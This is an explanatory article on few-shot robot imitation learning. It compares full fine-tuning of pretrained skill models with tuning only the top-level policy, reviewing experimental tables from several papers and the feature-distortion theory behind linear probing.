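# Fine-tuning a whole pretrained model on a few examples, compared with tuning only its top-level policy

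## What is the difference between tuning a whole model and tuning only its top-level policy?

Fine-tuning means taking a pretrained model, a neural network that has already learned from a large, broad dataset, and training it further on a smaller dataset for one task. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. The alternative is to freeze most of the weights at their pretrained values and train only one part of the network. In robotics, that part is often the top-level policy, a small network that chooses which learned movement the robot should make next. A second, frozen network then turns that choice into motor commands.

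With few examples, tuning only the top-level policy can work better than tuning the whole model, even though full fine-tuning can reach every setting of the weights that partial tuning can, and many more. In *Robust Policy Learning via Offline Skill Diffusion*, Kim, Yoo and Woo (2024) adapted simulated robots to new tasks from three demonstrations each, and in some cases tuning the top-level policy alone earned more reward than tuning the whole controller. They suspected that the cause was a mismatch between the states in the demonstrations and the states the robot reaches on its own. Whether they are right depends on which weights each procedure changes and on what exactly got worse.

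### A robot arm in a kitchen

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors* (Pertsch, Lee and Lim, 2020) uses a simulated kitchen where a seven-jointed arm can manipulate seven objects, including a microwave, a kettle, a burner and a light switch. At each moment the controller receives the state, 30 numbers that describe the arm's motion and where the objects are. It returns an action, which sets the speed of each joint and the opening of the gripper. Human operators had steered the arm by remote control through 400 recorded sequences of four manipulations each. Suppose a person now demonstrates a new sequence three times: open the microwave, move the kettle, turn on the burner, switch on the light. The recordings contain each of these movements, but never in this order.

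The simplest way to learn from the recordings is behavioural cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning with states as inputs and the operator's actions as the right answers. The policy, a network with weights θ, assigns a probability to each possible action a in each state s. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, write the loss in its standard form, which for a single task and N recorded pairs is

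$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The loss falls as the policy gives more probability to what the operator did. Its gradient, ∇L, lists how steeply the loss would rise with a slight increase in each weight separately. A gradient step moves all the weights slightly in the opposite direction: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where the small number η sets the step size. Pretraining repeats this step many thousands of times on the 400 recordings.

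Fine-tuning repeats the same training step on the three demonstrations, starting from the pretrained weights. The loss no longer includes the older recordings, so what the model learned about sliding a cabinet door survives only if the new updates happen not to overwrite it. The three demonstrations also provide very little data. If each lasts 250 time steps, together they supply 750 state–action pairs, and neighbouring pairs are nearly identical.

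Freezing a weight means skipping its update. The frozen part of the network still runs, and the gradient still passes through it to the trainable part, so it affects what that part learns.

### Skills as short codes

A policy that outputs one action at a time has no obvious top level. Pertsch and colleagues added one in SPiRL (skill-prior reinforcement learning), which treats a skill as a sequence of H consecutive actions and uses three networks. An encoder compresses the sequence into a vector z of ten numbers, and a decoder expands z back into H actions. The third network, the skill prior, takes only the current state and outputs a probability distribution over z. If the gripper already holds the kettle, for example, the prior should favor vectors that decode to lifting over those that decode to sweeping.

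The encoder q and the decoder p train together on random stretches from the recordings. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid \mathbf{a})}\big[\log p(\mathbf{a}\mid z)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid \mathbf{a})\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term measures how closely the actions match the originals after being compressed to z and expanded again. The second is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It pulls the encoder's codes towards a standard bell curve p(z) centred on zero, so that a z drawn from the curve should decode to something like a real movement. Without the penalty, the encoder could scatter its codes widely, leaving gaps that decode to useless motion. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty relative to reconstruction accuracy, and in the kitchen it was only 0.0005. The prior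 is trained at the same time to match the codes that the encoder produces for stretches beginning in each state. A block on the gradient stops the prior's training from altering the encoder.

For a new task, a top-level policy π(z | s) replaces the prior. It starts as a copy of the prior's weights and picks a new z every H steps, and the frozen decoder turns each z into actions. In the original work, this policy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each completed manipulation and a penalty for diverging from the prior.

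Few-shot imitation, learning a task from a handful of demonstrations, needs another training signal, and there are two ways to get one. In *Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skills*, Pertsch, Lee and colleagues (2021) run the demonstrations through the pretrained encoder and train a network to predict the resulting codes from the state, though they then use that network to guide reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues instead run the top-level policy and the decoder together, measure the error in reproducing the demonstrated actions, and backpropagate that error through the frozen decoder.

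The original SPiRL decoder receives only z, so the arm carries out each stretch of H actions without adjusting to what happens along the way. In 2020 Pertsch and colleagues also tried giving the decoder the state at the start of the stretch, and found that later learning became less stable. A year later Pertsch and colleagues gave it the current state at every step, as a "closed-loop" decoder π(a | s, z), and performance improved. Kim and colleagues test both kinds and call the closed-loop one SPiRL-c. A closed-loop decoder can correct a slightly crooked grasp halfway through, but an unfamiliar state can now cause errors in the decoder as well as in the top-level policy.

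### Which weights move

Top-level tuning changes π(z | s) and leaves the decoder unchanged. In the kitchen, it can alter when the arm reaches for the kettle, but not how codes map to lifting motions. This should be enough for three demonstrations that only reorder familiar movements.

"Full" tuning refers to two procedures in this literature. In the first, which Kim and colleagues mark with an asterisk, both the top-level policy and the decoder change. The second, used by Hakhamaneshi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) in *Hierarchical Few-Shot Imitation with Skill Transition Models*, resumes training with the whole pretraining objective on ten demonstrations. This changes the encoder, the decoder and the network that chooses skills, over 50 passes through the data at the same learning rate as in pretraining. The encoder isn't used while the arm is acting, but during this kind of tuning it supplies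 the codes from which the other two networks learn, so changing it also changes the meaning of z. Both procedures can teach the arm a movement that no existing code produces, but they can also spoil the kettle lift it learned from the 400 recordings.

### Frozen first or frozen last

Outside robotics, a common way to train only part of a network is linear probing, which freezes the opposite end of the network from top-level policy tuning. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) write a classifier as f(x) = vᵀg_B(x). The feature extractor g, with weights B, turns an input such as a photograph into a list of features, and the head v, a single linear layer, turns the features into an answer. Linear probing keeps B at its pretrained value and fits only v, while full fine-tuning updates both.

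Linear probing and tuning only the top-level policy both freeze most of the model, but they preserve different things. In linear probing, the data pass through the frozen part first and then the trained head. This preserves how the network describes its input, but the head can learn to turn that description into any answer. In a skill hierarchy, the state goes through the trained policy first and then the frozen decoder. This preserves a repertoire of movements, but the network that interprets the state can change as much to fit the three demonstrations as it could under full tuning. A badly fitted head gives a wrong answer, while a badly fitted top-level policy may perform the wrong movement well, such as lifting the kettle when it should have moved on to the burner.

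The trained parts also differ in size. A linear head is about the simplest model one can fit. SPiRL's skill prior, from which the top-level policy starts, has six layers of 128 units. That gives it tens of thousands of weights, more than enough to memorise 750 pairs. A theorem about linear heads on frozen features therefore does not carry over to skill hierarchies without further argument, and the top-level policy can still overfit when the decoder is frozen.

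### Four kinds of damage

A single average score after fine-tuning can drop for at least four reasons, and each calls for its own measurement.

Overfitting is the most familiar problem. The policy reproduces the three demonstrations but fails when the kettle stands ten centimetres to the left. One way to detect it is to compare the error on the training demonstrations with the error on fresh demonstrations of the same task. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, did this for four kinds of policy on a cheap real arm, with 25 demonstrations held out of training. Models trained on only 12 demonstrations fitted them almost perfectly and had the lowest training loss in the study, but they also had the lowest success rate. One type, ACT, completed the task once in 40 attempts. Yadav and colleagues instead compare how the tuned robot performs in the setting of its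 demonstrations (in-distribution) with how it performs when the objects, positions, lighting or camera angles change (out-of-distribution). They use the gap in performance to measure overfitting.

Held-out demonstrations cannot reveal the second problem, covariate shift, because they contain only states that the demonstrator reached. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) defines it as a mismatch between the trajectories that the learned policy produces and those of the expert. When a small error leaves the gripper in a position that no demonstration includes, the next action is worse, and the errors can compound. Only rollouts, in which the policy acts on its own from start to finish, reveal this problem. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), the best saved version of a policy for one simulated task succeeded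 in 80.7% of attempts, while the version with the lowest held-out loss succeeded in 2.7%.

Still, a policy with low held-out error can fail in rollouts for reasons other than covariate shift. The policy with the lowest held-out error in Cowling's study succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts, and in 96% of the attempts the arm never left its resting position, so it had no chance to drift into unfamiliar states. Its demonstrations began with an idle pause. Cutting that pause from the training data raised success from 5% to 49% in matched runs, which suggests that the policy had learned to stay still. A sharper test for covariate shift would record the states the robot visits and check whether its actions get worse as those states move away from the demonstrated ones.

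Measuring forgetting requires testing the old tasks as well as the new ones. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) reports that after a large robot model was fine-tuned, its success rate reached 93% on the new tasks but fell from 90.8% to 16.6% on ten earlier ones. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) measures forgetting as negative backward transfer, which is each task's success rate just after it was learned minus its success rate after later training, averaged over tasks. A policy that was never good at the old tasks also scores well on this measure, because its success rate has little room to fall, so the raw success rates need to be reported too. In a skill hierarchy with a frozen decoder, forgetting is easy to undo, because only the top-level policy has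 changed and an engineer who kept the old copy can reload it.

The last kind of damage is unstable training, where the same procedure on the same data works on one run and fails on the next. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) measured this in language models as the spread of scores across runs that differ only in the random seed, which sets chance details such as the order of the examples. They count a run as failed if the final model is no more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. On one task with two possible answers, the failed runs had a training loss stuck near 0.69, the loss from random guessing, whereas overfitted models have a very low training loss. Small datasets produced more failed runs, but training on them for as many steps as on the full dataset almost removed the difference.

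Comparisons on robots also need repeated training runs. Cowling trained the pretrained model SmolVLA four times on the same 200 demonstrations. Held-out errors differed by about 1%, yet the arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten attempts. With that much spread, a comparison between one fully tuned model and one partly tuned model could come out either way by luck.

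## What did the few-shot imitation experiments show?

The main evidence that full tuning can do worse than top-level tuning is a single table of results, which Kim and colleagues compiled to show that their own method, DuSkill, adapts well to new conditions. The relevant comparison is between two versions of SPiRL-c, one of the older methods they tested alongside it.

### The Meta-World test

Meta-World is a collection of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Kim and colleagues chained four of them together, so the arm has to slide a puck, close a drawer, press a button and open a door in a prescribed order. The controller receives 140 numbers describing the arm and the objects, and outputs three numbers for the direction of the hand and one for the gripper. Hand-written programs supplied the demonstrations. There were 20 for each of the 6 to 16 conditions in the pretraining data, and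 three for each new condition in the test. The highest possible reward is 4, and each result comes from three random seeds.

Each sub-task has a time limit in the speed domain, an energy budget in the energy domain, and a wind that disturbs the arm in the wind domain. A parameter between 0 and 8 sets the limit, budget or wind strength for each sub-task. At the easiest level, "source", the parameter is always 4 in both pretraining and test. Only the order of the sub-tasks is new, as in the three kitchen demonstrations that reorder familiar movements.

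Levels 1 to 3 change the parameters as well. At level 1, for example, every pretraining sequence has the drawer at setting 6, while one test sequence has it at setting 2. A count of the sequences listed in the appendix gives the number of test pairings of sub-task and setting that never occur in pretraining: none at the source level, 3 out of 12 at level 1, 29 out of 36 at level 2 and 35 out of 36 at level 3. A decoder that could only replay old movements would therefore have almost none that suited level 3, though one that could interpolate between settings it has seen might manage.

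The table gives the average reward of SPiRL-c and its fully tuned counterpart SPiRL-c*, with the spread that Kim and colleagues report.

| Domain | Level | Top-level policy only (SPiRL-c) | Top-level policy and decoder (SPiRL-c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Source | 3.62 ± 0.35 | 3.72 ± 0.19 |
| Speed | 1 | 3.41 ± 0.50 | 3.51 ± 0.25 |
| Speed | 2 | 3.33 ± 0.44 | 3.24 ± 0.23 |
| Speed | 3 | 2.87 ± 0.47 | 3.12 ± 0.22 |
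| Energy | Source | 2.83 ± 0.39 | 1.60 ± 0.33 |
| Energy | 1 | 1.90 ± 0.45 | 1.19 ± 0.13 |
| Energy | 2 | 1.77 ± 0.26 | 0.91 ± 0.19 |
| Energy | 3 | 0.89 ± 0.18 | 2.02 ± 0.24 |
| Wind | Source | 2.83 ± 0.39 | 3.92 ± 0.10 |
| Wind | 1 | 1.90 ± 0.45 | 3.71 ± 0.29 |
| Wind | 2 | 1.77 ± 0.26 | 3.24 ± 0.24 |
| Wind | 3 | 0.89 ± 0.18 | 3.04 ± 0.29 |

The evidence for freezing the decoder comes from the first three energy rows. At the source level, where the arm needed no new movements, tuning the decoder as well lowered the score by 1.23 points out of 4. The score fell by 0.71 at level 1 and 0.86 at level 2, and these drops were also larger than the reported spreads. At level 3, full tuning scored more than twice as high as tuning with the decoder frozen.

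In the speed domain, full tuning did slightly better in three of the four rows. But the gaps are 0.09 to 0.25, and with three seeds and spreads of up to 0.5, they could easily be due to chance.

The wind results are too unreliable to support a conclusion about freezing. They appear to show top-level tuning doing much worse, but the SPiRL-c figures for wind are identical to those for energy in all four averages and all four spreads. Two separate experiments would almost never produce eight matching numbers, so one set is very probably a copying error. The same repetition appears in the AAAI proceedings, where Kim and colleagues published the work in March 2024, and in the revision they posted that August. The wind figures for SPiRL-c* at levels 2 and 3 also match those for another method, FIST*.

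This also casts some doubt on the energy results, because the table doesn't show which set of numbers is the original. If the repeated numbers came from the wind experiment, the true energy scores for top-level tuning are missing, and so is nearly all the evidence that it can outperform whole-model tuning. The accompanying text is slightly reassuring, because Kim and colleagues write that SPiRL-c beats SPiRL-c* "in some cases", which would be odd if the only case were a lead of 0.09 at speed level 2. But they may have relied on the faulty table when they wrote that.

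The reversal at energy level 3 is also puzzling. Between levels 2 and 3, the reward of SPiRL-c* rose from 0.91 to 2.02, and that of SPiRL*, a fully tuned version with an open-loop decoder, rose from 0.47 to 1.69. Every other method did worse at level 3, as one would expect on harder tasks. Full tuning may overtake top-level tuning because tuning the decoder helps once nearly every movement is new, but that would not explain why the two SPiRL methods got higher rewards on the harder tasks. FIST* also had a tuned decoder, and its reward fell from 1.85 to 1.04.

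### An explanation without a measurement

Kim and colleagues give a one-sentence explanation for the cases where top-level tuning won: "fine-tuning the entire model with a few samples might cause a covariant shift". They evidently mean covariate shift. They did not record which states the arm visited under either kind of tuning, or test whether its actions got worse in unfamiliar states. Overfitting, a damaged decoder or unstable training could also lower the average reward.

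Covariate shift can also affect a robot with a newly tuned top-level policy and a frozen decoder. It trains on the same three demonstrations and can drift away from them when it acts on its own. For covariate shift to explain the results, the drift would have to be worse, or harder to recover from, when tuning also changes the decoder. That is plausible for a closed-loop decoder, which reacts to the state directly, but the rewards alone cannot confirm it.

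The training settings are a more mundane possible explanation. For SPiRL, the appendix lists one learning rate, 0.001, with batches of 128 and 100,000 training steps, and gives no separate values for fine-tuning. If the same settings applied to the three demonstrations, and each demonstration lasted 300 steps, training would draw each short stretch of behaviour about 14,000 times. With these settings, a decoder might well lose movements that a lower learning rate or an earlier stop would have preserved. The energy results compare freezing with only one recipe for full tuning, and there is no sign that Kim and colleagues tried to find a good one.

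Their other experiments suggest that the type of decoder matters more than whether it is tuned. They built a version of SPiRL-c with a diffusion decoder, which starts from random noise and removes a little at each of 50 steps to produce an action. At energy level 3, this version earned 3.16, compared with 0.89 for the ordinary SPiRL-c with a frozen decoder and 2.02 with a tuned one.

DuSkill goes further by splitting each skill into two vectors. One encodes what the movement accomplishes, such as closing the drawer, and the other encodes how the conditions alter it, such as closing it fast. Two diffusion networks, one for each vector, together determine the action. The top-level policy chooses both vectors, so it can combine them in ways that never occurred in pretraining. With the decoder frozen, DuSkill scored between 3.44 and 3.99 in every row. This shows that a frozen decoder can be good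 enough for new conditions if it can produce a broad range of behaviors. Kim and colleagues did not test DuSkill with a tuned decoder, so whether tuning would have helped or hurt is unknown.

### The first citation: one demonstration in the kitchen

Kim and colleagues describe the shift as common in few-shot imitation and cite two earlier studies. The first, by Hakhamaneshi and colleagues, introduced FIST (few-shot imitation with skill transition models).

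FIST addresses a weakness in SPiRL's skill prior, which takes only the current state as input. Once the microwave is open, the kettle, the burner and the light switch are all reasonable next targets, and nothing in the state indicates which one the demonstrator chose. The corresponding network in FIST also takes a future state as input, and during pretraining it learns which skill leads from the current state to the future one in ten steps.

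When the robot acts, that future state comes from a demonstration. FIST finds the demonstrated state closest to the robot's current one, takes the state ten steps later in the same demonstration, and picks a skill that leads there. It repeats the search after every action. To measure closeness, FIST uses a learned distance, which Hakhamaneshi and colleagues trained to place states ten steps apart on the same trajectory close together and other states far apart. Because FIST consults the demonstration at every step, it can follow a new sequence without changing any weights.

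Hakhamaneshi and colleagues tested full tuning in the simulated kitchen, with one demonstration per task. Each task had four sub-tasks, all of which had appeared in pretraining, and the score is the number of sub-tasks the arm completes in the right order. They compared untuned FIST with SPiRL before and after tuning all of SPiRL's networks on the demonstration.

| Sequence | SPiRL, no tuning | SPiRL, all networks tuned | FIST, no tuning |
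|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle, bottom burner, slide cabinet, hinge cabinet | 2.4 ± 0.35 | 0.8 ± 0.19 | 4.0 ± 0.0 |
| Kettle, top burner, light switch, slide cabinet | 1.1 ± 0.22 | 0.5 ± 0.16 | 3.8 ± 0.19 |
| Microwave, kettle, slide cabinet, hinge cabinet | 1.0 ± 0.37 | 1.1 ± 0.22 | 4.0 ± 0.0 |
| Top burner, bottom burner, slide cabinet, hinge cabinet | 0.6 ± 0.25 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 4.0 ± 0.0 |

Tuning made SPiRL worse on three sequences and made no real difference on the fourth. Averaged over all four, the score fell from about 1.3 completed sub-tasks to 0.6. The drop is striking because the tuned version had trained on the demonstration, while the untuned version had no information about the task and only chose skills that were likely in the pretraining data.

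FIST scored almost perfectly with a skill model very similar to SPiRL's, so the pretrained skills were probably adequate for all four sequences, and untuned SPiRL mostly failed at choosing among them. Tuning might have made those choices worse or damaged the movements themselves. Training only the top-level policy would have distinguished these possibilities. If SPiRL had dropped to 0.8 on the first sequence with its decoder frozen, changes to the decoder could not have been the cause. Hakhamaneshi and colleagues did not include that version, so their experiment compares tuning everything with tuning nothing.

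Their diagnosis also differs from the one Kim and colleagues cite them for. They write that tuning on a single demonstration may cause "over-fitting", though again no separate measurement confirms this. They warn of drift elsewhere, but attribute it to the small dataset and the length of the tasks, not to tuning every network instead of one.

As in the Meta-World test, the tuning recipe may be to blame. The learning rate carried over from pretraining, 0.001, is high for a network that is supposed to change only slightly. Tuning on one demonstration is also an extreme case. In *Comparing the Efficacy of Fine-Tuning and Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Imitation* (2023), fine-tuning did worse than meta-learning (training a network in advance to adapt quickly) with one example, but almost as well with ten.

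Hakhamaneshi and colleagues tuned the whole model in their main experiments and did not themselves conclude that freezing part of it is safer. When they tried tuning only the skill-choosing network on tasks with unfamiliar movements, they got no "meaningful results".

### The second citation: a top-level policy short of data

The other study that Kim and colleagues cite does mention covariate shift, but in the top-level policy. In *Learning and Retrieval from Prior Data for Skill-based Imitation Learning*, Nasiriany, Gao and colleagues (2022) present a method called SAILOR. They use "skill" for the low-level behaviour and "policy" for the network that chooses among skills. They criticise earlier methods for learning skills from the large old dataset but training the policy on the new demonstrations alone, which they write makes policies "prone to severe overfitting and covariate shift".

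That criticism applies to top-level tuning as much as to full tuning, since freezing the decoder gives the top-level policy no extra data. Someone who took the passage as practical advice would look for more data for the top level, as Nasiriany and colleagues did.

SAILOR searches the old recordings for behaviour that resembles the new task. The pretrained encoder turns ten-step stretches of the old recordings and the new demonstrations into skill vectors. SAILOR keeps the tenth of the old stretches whose vectors are closest to any new one, about 25,000 of 250,000. The top-level policy then trains on these stretches and the demonstrations.

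Nasiriany and colleagues tested this in CALVIN, a simulated playroom with a drawer, a sliding door, lights and three blocks. The old data were 2.3 million time steps of people operating a robot arm without a set task. The two new tasks, setting up the room and tidying it up, had 30 demonstrations each. Each demonstration had more than 570 steps, so each task had roughly 17,000 state–action pairs, over twenty times as many as in the three-demonstration kitchen example. An attempt counted as a success only if the arm completed every part of the task.

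| Old data used to train the top-level policy | Setting up, success (%) | Cleaning up, success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 ± 2.2 | 70.0 ± 0.8 |
| The most similar 10% of candidates | 77.3 ± 3.1 | 88.0 ± 5.1 |
| A random 10% of candidates | 82.0 ± 3.7 | 55.3 ± 7.3 |
| All of it | 64.3 ± 10.8 | 65.3 ± 7.3 |

Retrieval raised success by 12 points on one task and 18 on the other, over three seeds. In the cleaning-up task, the old data had to be relevant, because randomly chosen data did worse than none. In the setting-up task, random data worked at least as well as the selected data. Nasiriany and colleagues suggest that setting up involves a wider range of behaviour, or that the old recordings happened to contain more data useful for that task.

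The gains from retrieval support the idea that a top-level policy trained on a small dataset lacks data. But they don't distinguish overfitting from covariate shift, because retrieval should reduce both. The retrieved stretches make the demonstrations harder to memorise, and they also show the policy what to do in states that the demonstrations never reach.

SAILOR provides no evidence on whether to freeze the decoder, because Nasiriany and colleagues kept training the skill model while they trained the top-level policy, and they report no version with the skills frozen. According to the appendix, this further training mixed old recordings with new demonstrations, whereas Kim and colleagues trained the decoder in SPiRL-c* on only the three new demonstrations.

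In the same study, ordinary full tuning greatly improved one of the comparison methods, a recurrent network that predicts actions directly and has no separate skills. Trained on the 30 demonstrations alone, the network succeeded in 33.0% of attempts at setting up and 41.0% at cleaning up. When Nasiriany and colleagues pretrained it on the old data and then tuned all of it on the same demonstrations, success rose to 72.8% and 61.8%. Thirty long demonstrations were evidently enough for full tuning to keep much of what pretraining had provided. However, results varied enough between seeds that the researchers ran six instead of the usual three.

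Results on a real robot were less encouraging. On a task that involved putting toy food into a pan, the pretrained and fully tuned network succeeded in 23.3% of 30 attempts, while a skill-based model trained without the old data reached 53.3%. Nasiriany and colleagues suspected that pretraining had biased the network towards the mixed behaviour in the old recordings, so it never specialised in the new task. If they are right, tuning changed the network too little, which is the opposite of forgetting. However, there was only one trained model of each kind, so chance could explain part of the gap.

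### Later comparisons

*QueST* (2024), published a few months after DuSkill, made a more direct comparison. Its method represents a movement as a short sequence of codes from a fixed vocabulary of about 1,000. A top-level policy predicts the codes from camera images and an instruction, and a decoder turns them into actions. Pretraining covered 90 tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for household manipulation. The test used eight longer tasks, with five demonstrations per task and nine random seeds.

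Tuning both the top-level policy and the decoder gave the best result, a success rate of about 69%. Freezing the decoder lowered the rate by only 1.5 points, and the model still beat every competing method. Tuning the decoder brought no gain for VQ-BeT, a competing method that also picks from learned codes. Full tuning did no visible harm in this experiment, but it could add little because each long task combines two tasks from the same family as the pretraining set, so the frozen decoder could already produce most of the movements needed.

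This contrasts with the energy results of Kim and colleagues, where tuning the decoder as well lowered the score by about one point out of four, even though only the order of the sub-tasks was new. One possible reason is that the decoder in *QueST* receives only the codes, not the state, so an unfamiliar state cannot disturb it directly. SPiRL-c's decoder sees the state at every step and might learn bad reactions from three demonstrations. When the QueST researchers gave their decoder access to observations, success on the new tasks fell from 68.8% to 61.3%. But it also fell on the pretraining tasks, from 88.6% to 81.9%, so fine-tuning can't be the whole reason. Kim and colleagues could have tested this explanation with SPiRL's open-loop decoder, but they report that version only with the decoder tuned.

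More recent robotics work often freezes part of the pretrained model by default. In *SkillPlug*, Ding and Wang (2026) add a small library of skill vectors to an existing robot policy, along with a router that decides how to mix them. After pretraining, they freeze the skill vectors and the network that processes camera images, then tune only the router and the action head, the final part that outputs actions, on five or ten demonstrations. With five demonstrations per task on three groups of LIBERO tasks, adding the library raised success rates from 42–47% to 80–87%. The model without the library also had most of its weights frozen, since they tuned only its action head. The improvement is therefore evidence for the library, and they did not test full tuning.

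Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a frozen decoder with a tuned one in *Latent RL Priors for Data-Efficient Dexterous Manipulation*. They first trained the decoder to control a robot arm and hand, using 100,000 successful attempts in simulation. To adapt it to tasks with camera images, they trained a new network that converts the images into the decoder's input. Freezing the decoder worked better than tuning it, particularly when the hand had to align an object precisely. Their datasets ranged from dozens of demonstrations to thousands, so the comparison doesn't cover tuning on only a few. It does suggest that freezing can help even when demonstrations are less scarce. The decoder may have learned finer control in simulation than the new demonstrations could teach.

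Settling the original question would require starting from one pretrained skill model and tuning the top-level policy alone, the decoder alone, and both together. Each version would need its own best learning rate and stopping point, and many more than three seeds. Recording the states each robot visits would then show whether tuning the decoder increases the drift or just makes the movements worse. Until then, the energy results are a good reason to try freezing the decoder first when a few demonstrations only rearrange familiar movements. But they are too few and too doubtful to show that full tuning generally fails with little data, and the role of covariate shift remains a guess.

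## How can training every layer damage features that were already good?

Full tuning may also cause the drop by damaging the pretrained weights, regardless of which states the robot reaches afterwards. Kumar and colleagues developed a mathematical theory of such damage to explain why image classifiers often get worse at unfamiliar pictures after full fine-tuning. They attribute it to feature distortion, in which training changes the features of some inputs but not others, until no single head suits both.

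### A network with two linear layers

Kumar and colleagues prove their results for about the simplest network that has both features and a head:

$$f(x) = v^\top B x$$

The matrix B turns an input x of d numbers into k features for the head v. By assumption, an ideal pair, B⋆ and v⋆, gives the right answer for every input, familiar or not, and pretraining has already found features B₀ close to B⋆. Only the head still has to be learned, and it starts at zero or at random values, as is normal when a classifier gets a new task.

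The training inputs form the rows of a matrix X, and Y lists their labels. These inputs cover only some of the directions in the input space. An input u lies entirely outside them if it is perpendicular to every training input, so that Xu = 0. For a squared-error loss, the gradient for the features is

$$\nabla_B L = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

The gradient for the feature weights is a product of the head, the errors on the training examples and the matrix of training inputs, X. Since X comes last, multiplying the gradient by an input u that is orthogonal to every training input gives zero. Training therefore never changes the features of u, though it does change those of the training inputs.

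Full tuning also changes the head v and the features B together. If the training steps are very small, the matrix vvᵀ − BBᵀ stays constant, so the head cannot grow unless the features grow too. By the time full tuning has found a head that fits the training data, it has changed features that were already good.

### The damage in numbers

Suppose a network has two inputs and a single feature, B = (0.8, 0.6). The ideal head is 2, so the target weights are (1.6, 1.2). The only training example is the input (1, 0) with the label 1.6. The test input is (0, 1), and the right answer is 1.2.

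Linear probing keeps the features fixed and solves 0.8v = 1.6. This gives the ideal head, v = 2, so the network is correct on every input, including (0, 1).

Full tuning starts from the same features and a head of 0. With a step size of 0.1, the first step raises the head to 0.256 and leaves the features unchanged, because their gradient is proportional to the head. The second step raises the head to 0.479 and the first feature weight from 0.8 to 0.871. The second feature weight stays at 0.6 because the training input's second coordinate is zero.

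If the training steps are very small, the head squared minus the first feature weight squared keeps its starting value, 0 − 0.64. Training ends when the network fits its example, which requires the head times the first feature weight to equal 1.6. Solving these two equations gives a head of about 1.145 and feature weights of (1.397, 0.6). On the test input, the network then predicts 1.145 × 0.6 ≈ 0.69 instead of 1.2.

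| Procedure | Final head | Final features | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Full tuning, head starts at 0 | 1.145 | (1.397, 0.6) | 1.6 | 0.69 |
| The same, with the head learning ten times faster | 1.669 | (0.958, 0.6) | 1.6 | 1.00 |
| Full tuning, head starts at 2 | 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.6 | 1.2 |

All four procedures fit the training example perfectly, so the training loss doesn't show the damage. In the last row, no weights change because the probed head already produces the right label, so the error and every gradient are zero. This is the idea behind linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT), which first fits the head on frozen features and then trains the whole network.

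### What the theorem guarantees

The main result of Kumar and colleagues, Theorem 3.3, puts a lower limit on the out-of-distribution error of full tuning at every moment t of training:

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}(t)} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0,S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\;\varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2}-\epsilon\right)$$

Here L_ood is the average squared error on the test inputs, and w⋆ is the vector of target weights, (1.6, 1.2) in the example. φ measures how far the starting head is from the ideal one and is defined by φ² = |(v₀ᵀv⋆)² − (v⋆ᵀv⋆)²|. The error in the pretrained features is at most ε. The matrix Σ describes how the test inputs spread out, and its smallest singular value σ_min is above zero only if they extend in every direction. The cosine compares the directions that the features respond to (R₀) with the directions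 that the training data miss (S⊥). It is zero if some feature or combination of features does not respond to any of the directions that the training data miss.

In the worked example, the cosine is 0.6, φ is 4, the length of w⋆ is 2, and ε is zero. For test inputs that spread evenly in both directions, the limit is 0.27, and the actual error at the end of training is 0.51.

In the proof, inputs outside the training data keep their old features, so the network can get them right only if the head comes close to v⋆. But the head starts far away, and moving it that far also changes the features of the training inputs, which causes errors on those inputs. The limit holds at every t, so stopping early cannot avoid it.

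The guarantee weakens as ε, the error in the pretrained features, grows. Kumar and colleagues prove that as the features approach perfection, probing's out-of-distribution error becomes negligible compared with full tuning's. They also prove that when the features are imperfect, full tuning does better in-distribution because it can adjust them to fit the new data exactly. Their proof that LP-FT causes no distortion covers only perfect features, for which probing alone would already be enough.

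### Ten shifts in image classification

Kumar and colleagues then tested deep networks on ten pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. In Living-17, for example, the training pictures of bears show black bears and sloth bears, while the test pictures show brown bears and polar bears. In DomainNet, the network is trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. Another pair uses satellite images of North America for training and of Africa and Europe for testing. The researchers tried several learning rates for each method and used only in-distribution data to choose among them.

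| Method | In-distribution, average (%) | Out-of-distribution, average (%) | Living-17, out (%) | DomainNet, out (%) | CIFAR-10.1, out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 | 77.8 | 55.5 | 92.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 | 82.2 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 | 82.6 | 80.7 | 93.5 |

Probing beat full tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose makers tried to reproduce the original datasets as closely as possible, so the shift was small. Most of the average gap comes from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, where probing led by 18 to 24 points. It led by 3 to 6 points on the other five shifts where it won. The result also depended on the quality of the pretrained features. When the researchers repeated Living-17 with a weaker pretrained model, full tuning beat probing on the unfamiliar pictures, 71% to 66%.

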